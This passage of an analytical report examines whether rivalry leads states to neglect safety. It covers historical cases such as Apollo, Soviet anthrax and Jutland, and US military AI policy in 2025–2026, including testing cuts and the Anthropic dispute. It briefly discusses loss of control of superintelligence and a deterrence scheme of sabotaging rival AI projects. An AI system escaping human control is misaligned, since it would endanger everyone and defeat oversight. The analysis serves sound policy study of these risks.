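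These accidents fit the prediction that close rivals cut corners, with two qualifications. First, uncertainty about the Soviet programme encouraged NASA to take a risk. The Soviet Union hid its Moon programme while the Americans ran theirs in public, so only the Soviet side could see the gap clearly. In 1968, reports that the Soviet Union might soon send people around the Moon strengthened the case for sending Apollo 8 there on its rocket's first crewed flight, although the main reason was a delay to the lunar lander. Second, despite the race, NASA grounded its crews for about 20 months after the fire while engineers rebuilt the capsule.

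A fatal accident in the space race harmed the crew and their own country's programme but helped the other side. A disaster in the model hurts both sides, so each space agency had a stronger reason to be careful than the model's states do.

### South Africa and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

South Africa finished its first nuclear bomb in 1979 and had six by 1990, shortly before it gave them all up. They were simple fission bombs, not the thermonuclear kind that Emery-Xu and colleagues mention. In their account, South Africa avoided a race because it hid its progress from its rivals.

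South Africa is in the wrong place in the table. It was far behind both superpowers, so it belongs under a large hidden gap, where the predicted risk is high. It also did not hide its programme completely. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and pressure from several governments made South Africa abandon the test. Its engineers did take a real precaution by storing the two halves of each bomb in separate vaults. But South Africa was not trying to beat anyone to the bomb, so its care cannot show how secrecy affects states that are racing.

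The treaty is also weak evidence because states that promise not to build a weapon tend to be those that want it least, so their restraint may have little to do with seeing how far behind they are. Emery-Xu and colleagues name Argentina and Brazil as countries that could have built nuclear weapons but saw no point in racing. But each was the other's main rival, and neither had a commanding lead. In the 1970s and 1980s, both ran nuclear programmes that international inspectors could not fully examine. As relations improved, they opened their facilities to each other, and in 1991 they set up a joint inspection agency. Both later joined the treaty.

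Two fairly equal rivals therefore saw each other's work and stopped, although the table predicts that a small visible gap leads to a rush. Low enmity can explain this, because in the model, equals that can see each other choose complete safety if neither minds much who wins. North Korea, by contrast, could see an enormous gap but feared the United States enough to leave the treaty and test a bomb in 2006, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

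### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. The Soviet Union decided at about the same time to expand its own, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, then secretly broke it for two decades.

The United States destroyed its stocks of biological weapons openly, in front of American and foreign reporters. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, though its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviet scientists whom Raymond Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg interviewed all recalled the KGB telling them in briefings that the American work was continuing. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*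 (2012) reports the two researchers' view that the Soviet Union appears to have increased anthrax production because of this false belief.

American officials had encouraged the error through a secret deception campaign in the late 1960s, which falsely implied that there was a hidden American programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", in a passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They also say that the campaign's purpose remains unclear.

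Some Soviet officials probably knew the truth. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services saw evidence that the Americans had stopped, but may not have passed it on. Others had their own reasons to want a large programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money for genetics, in which Soviet science had fallen badly behind. He reportedly said the Communist Party's leaders would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. The military had considered closing the programme in the late 1960s, before he made his case, because it achieved so little.

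The programme's worst known accident happened in Sverdlovsk in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant and killed at least 68 people. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, attribute the leak to maintenance staff who failed to replace a filter. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, said that a technician had removed a clogged filter and left a note about it. According to his account in The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*, the plant was the busiest in its directorate. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most of the victims lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

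Misjudging a rival contributed to these deaths if a false belief about America raised production and the pressure to produce led to the missing filter. Both links are plausible, but only the first has direct support. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists cited the American threat as a reason to put performance before safety. But the Soviet programme had serious accidents before the United States started its own in 1943. In 1937 one of the Soviet programme's scientists caught plague in the laboratory, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people, and all three died.

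Installing a new filter would hardly have weakened the Soviet Union. The wish for effective weapons did not prevent this lapse, although it should prevent lapses of this kind. The government's response afterwards depended on who was in danger. After the plague deaths in Moscow, it moved the institute to an island. After Sverdlovsk, it blamed contaminated meat and moved production to a remote town in Kazakhstan, where scientists produced a strain three times as lethal. Russia did not admit the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak until 1992.

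### Poison gas

Germany took up chemical weapons partly because it feared what France was developing, but once gas warfare began, neither side could be in much doubt about who was ahead. The Germans released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915. Britain condemned the attack and used chlorine itself that September, at Loos. The National Army Museum describes how the unreliable wind blew the gas back into the British trenches in some places. *The Battle of Loos, 1915* puts British gas casualties at 2,632, though few of them died. The obvious precaution was to wait for a better wind, but that would have delayed a major offensive.

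In July 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs, and Britain needed more than a year to field its own. A factory at Chittening, near Bristol, began filling shells in 1918 without any ventilation. Bristol Museums quotes its managing director as reporting that after a few shifts "the entire personnel became casualties". *Mustard Gas History*, a newspaper report of an official hearing in 1924, puts casualties at a mustard gas factory at 1,400.

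The British government made some effort to protect workers. Arming All Sides' *Poison Gas* describes how it appointed medical officers to the gas factories, who introduced hygiene rules and regular days off. Still, opening a factory without ventilation clearly neglects safety, and here the link with rivalry is strong. Britain knew it was behind in a weapon that was injuring its soldiers every day, and its hurry to catch up harmed the factory workers. More information about German gas would not have made Chittening safer.

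### Battleships and Jutland

Britain and Germany competed to build large warships in the decade before the First World War. The ships took years to build and were hard to hide, so each navy knew roughly how many the other had. Uncertainty about future numbers still affected decisions. In 1909 the British government feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its programme, so it ordered eight ships instead of the four it had planned. The feared speed-up never happened, and by 1912 Britain was securely ahead.

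At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, three British battlecruisers (fast ships with battleship guns but thinner armour) blew up, killing more than 3,300 men. Many historians blame the way crews handled ammunition. To fire faster, sailors left open the doors that protected the magazines and piled bags of propellant between the magazines and the guns, so a hit on a turret could send flames down into the ship. The flagship, *Lion*, survived such a hit because its crew closed and flooded a magazine in time. Thin armour may also have contributed to the losses, and British propellant burned more violently than German propellant.

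This case shows more directly than any other how people give up safety for speed, but it does not fit the argument that states neglect safety because they cannot tell who is ahead. Britain brought 28 modern battleships to Jutland and Germany brought 16, and both knew that Britain had the larger fleet. Yet British crews took the risk of leaving the doors open, and British sailors died. The crews wanted to fire quickly in battle, especially after most of the German ships escaped from a fight in January 1915. The building race did not force them to leave the doors open.

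### How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

People who write about AI races usually compare them with the nuclear one. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, take nuclear arms control as their main guide because it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers reaching agreements they could verify. They also list differences between AI and nuclear weapons, some of which undermine the lessons of the nuclear race.

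Arms inspectors can measure physical objects. A 1987 treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz note that no comparable measurement can show whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Satellite photographs helped end the missile gap, but they cannot show what software does. Biological weapons are a better comparison in this respect, because a government can make them in ordinary-looking laboratories. The Soviet visitors of 1972 could see that one building was changing its purpose, but they could not rule out that its work had moved to another. A government that gave up some kind of military AI would have the same trouble convincing its rival that it had done so.

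**Civilian use.** Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian uses, but a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can track these materials, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty can allow power stations and forbid bombs. An AI model that plans deliveries may be able to help plan air strikes with little change. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium, but millions of civilian users need them too. The treaty's success is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if states lagging in AI could see that they were far behind. Civilian use could also make military AI safer, because ordinary users may find faults before soldiers depend on the system, although they won't find faults that appear only under attack.

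Companies lead AI development, whereas governments ran the nuclear programmes. These companies compete with one another as well as with foreign rivals, so they would still have reasons to hurry even if the United States and China knew exactly how their armed forces compared.

Companies also have an interest in what governments believe, as armed forces and scientists do. The US Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, and Ovchinnikov used the American threat to get money for genetics. Rendall and colleagues see a similar danger in AI. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States have created nearly all the talk of a Chinese race to superintelligence, and they add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. China's army is buying military AI, but governments should still ask who gains from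 an alarming estimate, as they should have done in 1960.

AI spreads faster than nuclear weapons did. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, even with the help of spies, because it had to build its own reactors and factories. Arbel and Tokson report that, according to the American company Anthropic, three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own.

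Fast copying reduces safety by shrinking the leader's lead, but it can also increase safety by making victory worth less. In the 2013 model, when both states know each other's strength, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity. If enmity is 1 and copying cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.1, the leader's safety falls from 30 to 10 percent. But if enmity also falls to 0.3 because a rival can soon copy the winner, a lead of 0.1 gives 33 percent safety. Governments that treat AI like the atomic bomb, as a prize that one side can keep for years, will respond to the smaller lead but overlook the lower value of winning.

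In most of these historical cases, the harm fell on the careless side's own people, such as factory workers, sailors and the residents of Sverdlovsk. The cases are good evidence that states neglect safety when the victims have little power. They are much weaker evidence about whether states would gamble with a disaster that hurts everyone, the kind the models assume. Many accidents with military AI would follow the same pattern as the historical cases, such as a drone attacking its own side. An accidental war would hurt both rivals, and Rendall and colleagues argue that losing control of a superintelligence could endanger all of humanity.

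The closest precedent for a shared disaster is an outbreak of a contagious disease. Zilinskas reports that in the early 1970s, smallpox escaped from a Soviet weapons test on an island and infected a scientist on a research ship. The scientist carried it to port, and several people died. Soviet officials showed some concern for safety by choosing an isolated island, but the virus they were testing in the open air could still have spread abroad. A single case cannot show how often governments take such risks.

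The nuclear race became less dangerous in one respect once each superpower had enough well-protected missiles to retaliate after any attack. Neither then needed to know exactly how strong the other was, because a moderate lead would not protect either from retaliation. AI has no equivalent so far. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposed substitute called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at it. To carry out the threat, a state would have to notice the project in time and know where to strike, and such knowledge of a rival is hard to get in AI. Rendall and colleagues add that cyberattacks might not work, and that bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war.

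The existing nuclear balance may still limit what a state can gain from AI. Arbel and Tokson argue that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks and would be hard to disable with a cyberattack. If so, even a large lead in AI would not let the United States attack China safely, and both countries would have less reason to take risks to get ahead. But this helps only if leaders believe it. A government that feared losing its nuclear forces to a rival's AI could put them on something like the airborne alert of the 1960s and accept more accidents as a result.

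## Are armed forces testing AI less carefully now, and is rivalry the cause?

In most of the historical cases, people's reasons for taking risks became public only years later. With military AI, some of the reasons are already public, because the US government has released many of its orders. Since 2025 it has halved the office that independently checks weapons tests, set short deadlines for fielding new AI models and told officials to treat delay as a risk. It has also ordered new testing methods and tightened its rules for software. China and Russia publish much less, so most of the evidence about causes is American.

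### The 2026 strategy

Hegseth set out the new approach in a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), issued on 9 January. He told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and chose seven projects to set the pace, including GenAI.mil, AI agents that help commanders run battles, and a competition to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Each project had six months to give a first demonstration and must report monthly on how fast it deploys.

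Under an order from Hegseth, the armed forces should get the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for testing. He made this a main criterion for buying them. In a month, testers can put a language model through thousands of automated questions, which should reveal its frequent errors, but they can't learn much about how soldiers use the model under pressure or what happens when an enemy feeds it false data. Rapid updates also make old test results less useful, because the new model may fail in different ways.

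Hegseth also told officials to eliminate "blockers" in a list of areas that includes test and evaluation. He could have meant that they should remove whatever slows testing down, which might lead to more tests, or that testing is itself an obstacle. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests the second reading. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by law. Congress still requires operational testing, in which ordinary troops try out a weapon in realistic conditions, before a major weapon goes into full production, but most AI software is not a major weapon programme.

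Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects their missions. The public text does not require counting failures or accidents. A system that failed often would presumably score badly anyway, but one that failed rarely and disastrously could score well for a long time.

### Cuts to the test office

The cuts to independent oversight came before the strategy. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, and its director warned in 2000 that the V-22 was not reliable enough. The services run the trials, while the office approves plans for the most important ones and reports on the results.

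On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that its staff would fall by just over half, from 94 to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. *Final Letter on GAO review of DOTE* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, cites a news report that the office's budget would fall by 80 percent. If both figures are right, the budget would fall from roughly $375 million a year to $75 million.

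In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth justified the cut by writing that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that made it harder to deliver the best weapons quickly. Neither reason depends on having a rival. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the department also wanted to reduce its whole workforce by 5 to 8 percent. But an 8 percent cut would have removed seven or eight people from the office, and the actual cut removed nearly 50, so general downsizing explains only a small part of the reduction.

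The cut affects the oversight of all kinds of weapons, but it may do more harm to the testing of AI. The services have tested aircraft and guns for decades, and their testers can probably manage with less supervision, whereas they are still working out how to test machine learning. The staff and budget figures show that supervision has fallen sharply, but not whether the services now run fewer or easier trials.

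### The rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. The January 2023 version requires realistic testing and designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve many of the most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike.

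President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, giving the department 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed on 3 September without any widely reported new version.

Analysts disagree about what the memorandum changes. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the update to the directive could bring a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai finds considerable continuity with the Biden administration. It says the main difference is that Biden relied more on civilian testing bodies and international norms, whereas Trump relies on national security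 contracts and military systems.

The memorandum gives some support to each reading. Trump wants officials to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but he also requires AI systems to be reliable, controllable and able to work outside the conditions their designers intended. He gave defence and intelligence officials until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI, and called for an AI test range if money is available. If officials carry out these orders, American testing could improve in some respects while independent oversight remains weaker.

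The Pentagon's doctrine on targeting (how US forces decide what to attack) refers to rivals more directly. The military approved a revision in April 2026 without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a forecast that faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". According to the doctrine, people initiate actions at present, but in future systems AI may initiate them while people monitor. Robert Work described this dilemma in 2016, and it now appears in official guidance, though only as a possible future.

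The revision also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. That assurance may rule out less than it seems to, because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Noah Tan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Congress may add its own rules, and a Senate panel has approved some, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

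### The dispute with Anthropic

In the January strategy, Hegseth also gave Pentagon officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, and told the department to use models free of company policies that limit lawful military uses. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It said current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons.

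In late February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes the company as "briefly banned". Engadget also reports military agreements with SpaceXAI in February and with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon in May.

The June memorandum made the government's position more permanent. Trump directed agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. He also ruled that no company should be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or to change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval.

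Both sides had a safety argument. A developer may know about weaknesses in its model that the buyer does not, so overriding the developer's limits removes a useful check. But troops also need to know that a supplier will not switch off or restrict a system during a war.

The dispute behind the ban was mostly about who decides how the armed forces use AI. Fear of falling behind China does not explain the ban well. Anthropic was one of the leading developers, and a government that mainly wanted the best AI as soon as possible could have accepted its conditions, especially as the Pentagon says its AI does not choose targets by itself. Domestic politics probably played a part too, since Hegseth put the order on contracts under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with realism, in a passage that also attacked diversity programmes. Officials who believe they are in a race may still have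 less patience with a company that refuses some of the work.

### What individual projects do

GAO published a report on the Pentagon's AI projects on 14 October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the more than 300 projects, including some that identify targets or process surveillance. They asked how closely the projects followed six principles the Pentagon set out in 2021.

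Most of the projects had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, and some were still at an early stage. But four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Six said their teams had identified risks in using their system in operations.

The sample is so small that, even if GAO had chosen the 10 projects at random, a result of four out of 10 would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. A single survey also cannot show whether practice has got worse. The staffing figures are clearer. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised its Responsible AI division, which helps teach staff about the principles, to hire 10 people. By February 2026 it had filled only three of the posts, and GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. The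 Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations, including one to deal with the shortage.

The Pentagon's rules for software have become stricter. Under guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers must treat code written by AI as unverified. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that this code must pass reviews and security tests that are as rigorous, or nearly as rigorous, as those for human-written code. A person must also approve any change AI makes to a safety-critical function. Armed forces want this kind of safety for their own sake.

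### When officials must count delay as a risk

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the use of defences against drones, some of which use AI. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes its main rules. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials can approve a system temporarily if tests indicate low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews of weapons should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need.

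Counting delay as a risk can be sensible. Suppose a base faces a 0.5 percent chance each day of a damaging drone attack that a new system would stop. Over another 60 days of testing, the chance of at least one attack would be 26 percent. If using the system now carries a 5 percent chance of an equally harmful accident that the testing would prevent, the base should use it now. If the daily chance of attack is only 0.05 percent, the risk over 60 days is 3 percent, so the base should wait. The decision depends on the threat to that base, not on the relative capability of American and Chinese AI.

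The memorandum does favour approval, because officials who refuse a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. According to the department's announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the new rules do not authorise officials to compromise the safety of the public or service members.

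Hegseth is also changing who tests autonomous weapons. On 30 September he created Project Agincourt, which is meant to produce an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Its two leaders wrote that results in competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems to expand, and that nobody would declare a system ready "on paper" (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). A competition will seldom reveal a fault that occurs once in 1,000 flights. Realistic trials with soldiers are good at revealing common faults, though, and early contact with users can make a system safer, as it did with the Kabul software.

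A Senate bill described in National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* would give a similar command its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. An organisation meant to field autonomous weapons would then also judge whether they were ready. The Pentagon is still working out the details of its own plan. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported new deadlines for it on 2 December.

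### Recent failures

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an AI-assisted report wrongly linked a Chinese ship to a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, a format that officers are used to trusting. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found the error.

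CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. The Pentagon did not reply to its questions. If the account is right, people made every important decision, but many of them apparently did not know that the central claim came from a chatbot. Officials told CNN that there was no single standard for checking AI-generated information, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Better testing might have made the error less likely. Requiring analysts to label such claims would have cost almost nothing and caused hardly any delay.

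Ynetnews gives the fear of falling behind China as one reason the US armed forces are adopting AI so quickly. That fear may help explain why analysts were using chatbots for this work, but not why there was no labelling rule, since such a rule would not have slowed the United States in any competition with China.

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that US forces also used AI in the war, relying on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. On 28 February, the first day of the campaign, a strike on a primary school in the city of Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. American officials told The New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding does not show whether Maven contributed to the mistake, so the strike is not yet evidence that AI was unreliable.

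In another case, a test revealed a fault and the programme slowed. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a US Navy trial off California, one drone boat stalled and another crashed into it. The Pentagon then paused a contract for control software. Such boats were part of an effort to field thousands of drones by that month, which officials had openly justified by China's advantage in numbers. The effort missed its target. Rivalry had helped set an ambitious deadline, but it did not force the Navy to field boats that didn't work.

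### China

Chinese regulations that took effect in February 2022 require tests of a weapon's performance, trials in realistic combat conditions and further checks once it is in service. The rules apply to military equipment in general, and they do not show how many trials an AI system gets or how often one fails. The procurement records that Reuters reviewed show what Chinese forces want to buy, but they are also poor evidence of how carefully those forces test it.

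In a 2021 position paper, the Chinese government called on states to keep weapons under human control. This commits China to less than it might seem, because at the United Nations it has defined the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. To meet the definition, a weapon must, among other things, be impossible to switch off once it has started.

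Chinese military authors worry about unreliable AI. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles in 2024 and found experts concerned about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. In July 2025 the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, warned that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately, and called for research on the ethical and legal problems. These articles show that Chinese officers know about the dangers, but published warnings may have little effect on programme managers who have deadlines to meet.

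China has domestic reasons both to hurry and to be careful. The Communist Party has set military goals for 2027, the army's centenary, and the deadline could tempt managers to skip tests, as a Soviet anniversary did before the R-16 disaster. Corruption could also let bad equipment through. In 2023 the army's procurement department asked the public to report corruption in its contracts since 2017, and the Party later expelled Li Shangfu, who had run the department for most of that time. But the Party also insists on controlling the army, which gives it a reason to keep decisions away from machines whatever the United States does.

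Many Chinese researchers believe that the United States is ahead, and several of the models predict the most risk-taking by a state that believes it is behind. Public evidence can't show whether this belief has led China to test less.

### Ukraine and Russia

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, jamming has pushed both sides towards autonomy. It cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often just before the drone reaches its target, so both countries have built drones that can fly the last stretch by themselves after a pilot has chosen the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

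At the midpoints of those ranges, 100 drones would hit 75 targets instead of 15. Even if one in 10 of those hits struck the wrong object, the army would still hit more than four times as many correct targets as before. An army fighting for survival would very likely accept such a system, whether or not it knew which side had the better AI.

Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that the V2U, a new Russian attack drone, could search for and select targets on its own. But jamming has also encouraged a technology that keeps people in control. Both armies fly drones controlled through a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot can steer until impact.

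The war in Ukraine has made some kinds of testing faster and more realistic. Ukrainian developers can learn within days how well a drone works under Russian jamming, and in July 2025 Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence technology, began inviting foreign companies to send weapons for trials at the front. Such trials quickly reveal if a drone often misses, but they are worse at revealing if it occasionally attacks civilians, because soldiers in the middle of a battle may never learn what it hit.

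Each army can also take apart the other's crashed drones, so both know far more about their enemy's technology than the United States and China know about each other's. Both armies have still given machines more control. The need to win the war is enough to explain this, even without uncertainty about who is ahead.

### Rivalry, war and domestic politics

The explanations for the main changes differ a good deal:

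| Change | How a rival enters the official reasons | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut to the US test office, May 2025 | The stated reasons were efficiency and speed | Savings and dislike of bureaucracy |
| US AI strategy, January 2026 | It describes a race in which the United States leads | Slow use of commercial AI |
| Ban on Anthropic, February 2026 | Rivalry was at most in the background | Control over suppliers, domestic politics |
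| US targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Rivals' AI may require full autonomy in future | A review that took several years |
| US counter-drone rules, September 2026 | Drone attacks are the stated concern | Immediate need to protect forces and bases |
| More autonomous drones in Ukraine and Russia | The enemy jams radio links | Wartime need |

When American leaders mention rivals, they usually claim to be ahead. In the January strategy, Hegseth wrote that the armed forces "must build on" their lead. In the June memorandum, Trump spoke of maintaining America's technical advantage and accused competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. The leaders worry most clearly about a domestic gap, between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff, which Trump wants to close. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*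 (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, thinks the department has historically used too little AI.

In the simplest model, a competitor that is only slightly ahead still cuts back on safety. Hegseth's haste could therefore make sense if he thinks the American lead is small or likely to shrink. Rivalry would then be the cause of his haste, but uncertainty about who is ahead would not.

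In the June memorandum, Trump told intelligence agencies to give priority to studying foreign AI, which suggests he thought they did not know enough about it. But he did not give a lack of knowledge as a reason to move faster. Officials rarely admit in public that they may be behind, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

The war with Iran began nine months after the cut to the test office and seven weeks after Hegseth issued the strategy, so it cannot have caused the cut or the push for speed, though it may have strengthened that push. The surprise over DeepSeek came in January 2025, before all the American changes in the table, so fear of Chinese progress could have contributed to any of them.

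A general campaign against bureaucracy explains the test-office cut better than that fear does, because Hegseth reduced oversight of tests for all kinds of weapons rather than mainly removing checks that slow down AI. A struggle over control better explains why Trump banned one of the best American AI companies, since a government driven mainly by that fear should have kept every leading supplier. Rivalry has more to do with the deadlines and with plans for greater autonomy. Even the 30-day deadline for new models, however, measures the armed forces against what American companies have released, not against what China has fielded.

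Officials' stated reasons are imperfect evidence, because officials who want to weaken a rule have an incentive to mention China whether or not it is their real concern. Records of the Barrier Removal Board's decisions would be better evidence. They could show which testing requirements the board has waived, for which systems, and whether the people requesting a waiver cited something a rival had built or only their own deadline.

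## Would telling rivals more make them safer?

If the Pentagon published the decisions of its Barrier Removal Board, Chinese officials would read them too. They might conclude that American weapons are less dependable than they look, or that China should drop some tests as well. War on the Rocks quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, on the value of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. A state can disclose how capable its systems are, how it tests them, safety techniques that a rival could copy, or accidents as they happen. Some of this information would calm a race, but some could make it worse.

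### How capable its systems are

Knowing who is ahead helps most when the gap is wide. In the simplest model, a leader whose rival cannot catch up can be careful, while two strong states that discover they are close give up most of their safety. Adding luck to the model does not reliably change this. A government would therefore need to know the size of the gap to decide whether to reveal its strength, but it cannot see the gap.

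A state's own capability gives it only a rough idea of whether openness would lower the risk. When enmity is 1 and the capability range is 2, openness on both sides lowers the risk only if the laggard has less than half the leader's capability. A state with a capability of 1.9 is almost certainly the leader, but there is only a 48 percent chance that its rival is below 0.95, half its own level. For a state in the middle of the range, there is a 25 percent chance that the gap is wide enough.

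Openness between the United States and China may do harm. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Several models predict that a laggard in that position will take the most risks, and publishing accurate figures would confirm China's belief. But a perceived lead can also make talks easier. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that Trump's confidence in an American lead gives him more room to approve discussions with China.

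In some markets, sellers reveal their quality even when no rule requires it. If the best sellers can easily prove their quality, buyers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent, so the next best have to prove theirs too. This rarely happens with military AI, because strong and weak states both have reason to stay silent.

### How it tests them

A state that knows its rival's strength may still fear that the rival is neglecting safety. In the game with two equal states, when a rival's safe victory is worth 0.6, a state gains 0.02 by being careful if its rival is careful too, but loses 0.14 if the rival rushes. It should therefore be careful only if it is at least 87.5 percent sure that the rival will be.

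A government can't inspire that much confidence by publishing its testing policy, since a careless government could publish the same one. It needs a costly signal, an action that is much harder for a careless government to take than for a careful one. It could spend money on test ranges it would not otherwise need, pass a law letting its legislature block untested weapons, or invite foreign officers to watch its trials.

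Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival tests properly. If 95 percent of careful states and 90 percent of careless ones would publish a good policy, publication raises its estimate only to 51 percent. If 60 percent of careful states and 5 percent of careless ones would invite observers, an invitation raises the estimate to 92 percent, enough to make the government's own care worthwhile. If the rival doesn't invite observers, the government should lower its estimate to 30 percent, even though many careful states would refuse to invite them in order to protect secrets.

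Governments also send signals they do not intend. Chinese officials cannot see American test results, but they can read that the Pentagon cut its independent test office by half. The services may still test as carefully as before, but the cut makes that harder to believe.

Bessent said in November 2026 that the United States expected to exchange best practices with China for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times. Exchanging methods could help both countries test better, but it would be weak evidence of what either does in practice, because neither has to show that it uses the methods.

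Even a state that gave inspectors full access to its AI systems might not be able to prove that they were safe. The inspectors could confirm that trials took place, but not that the systems would behave well in a war.

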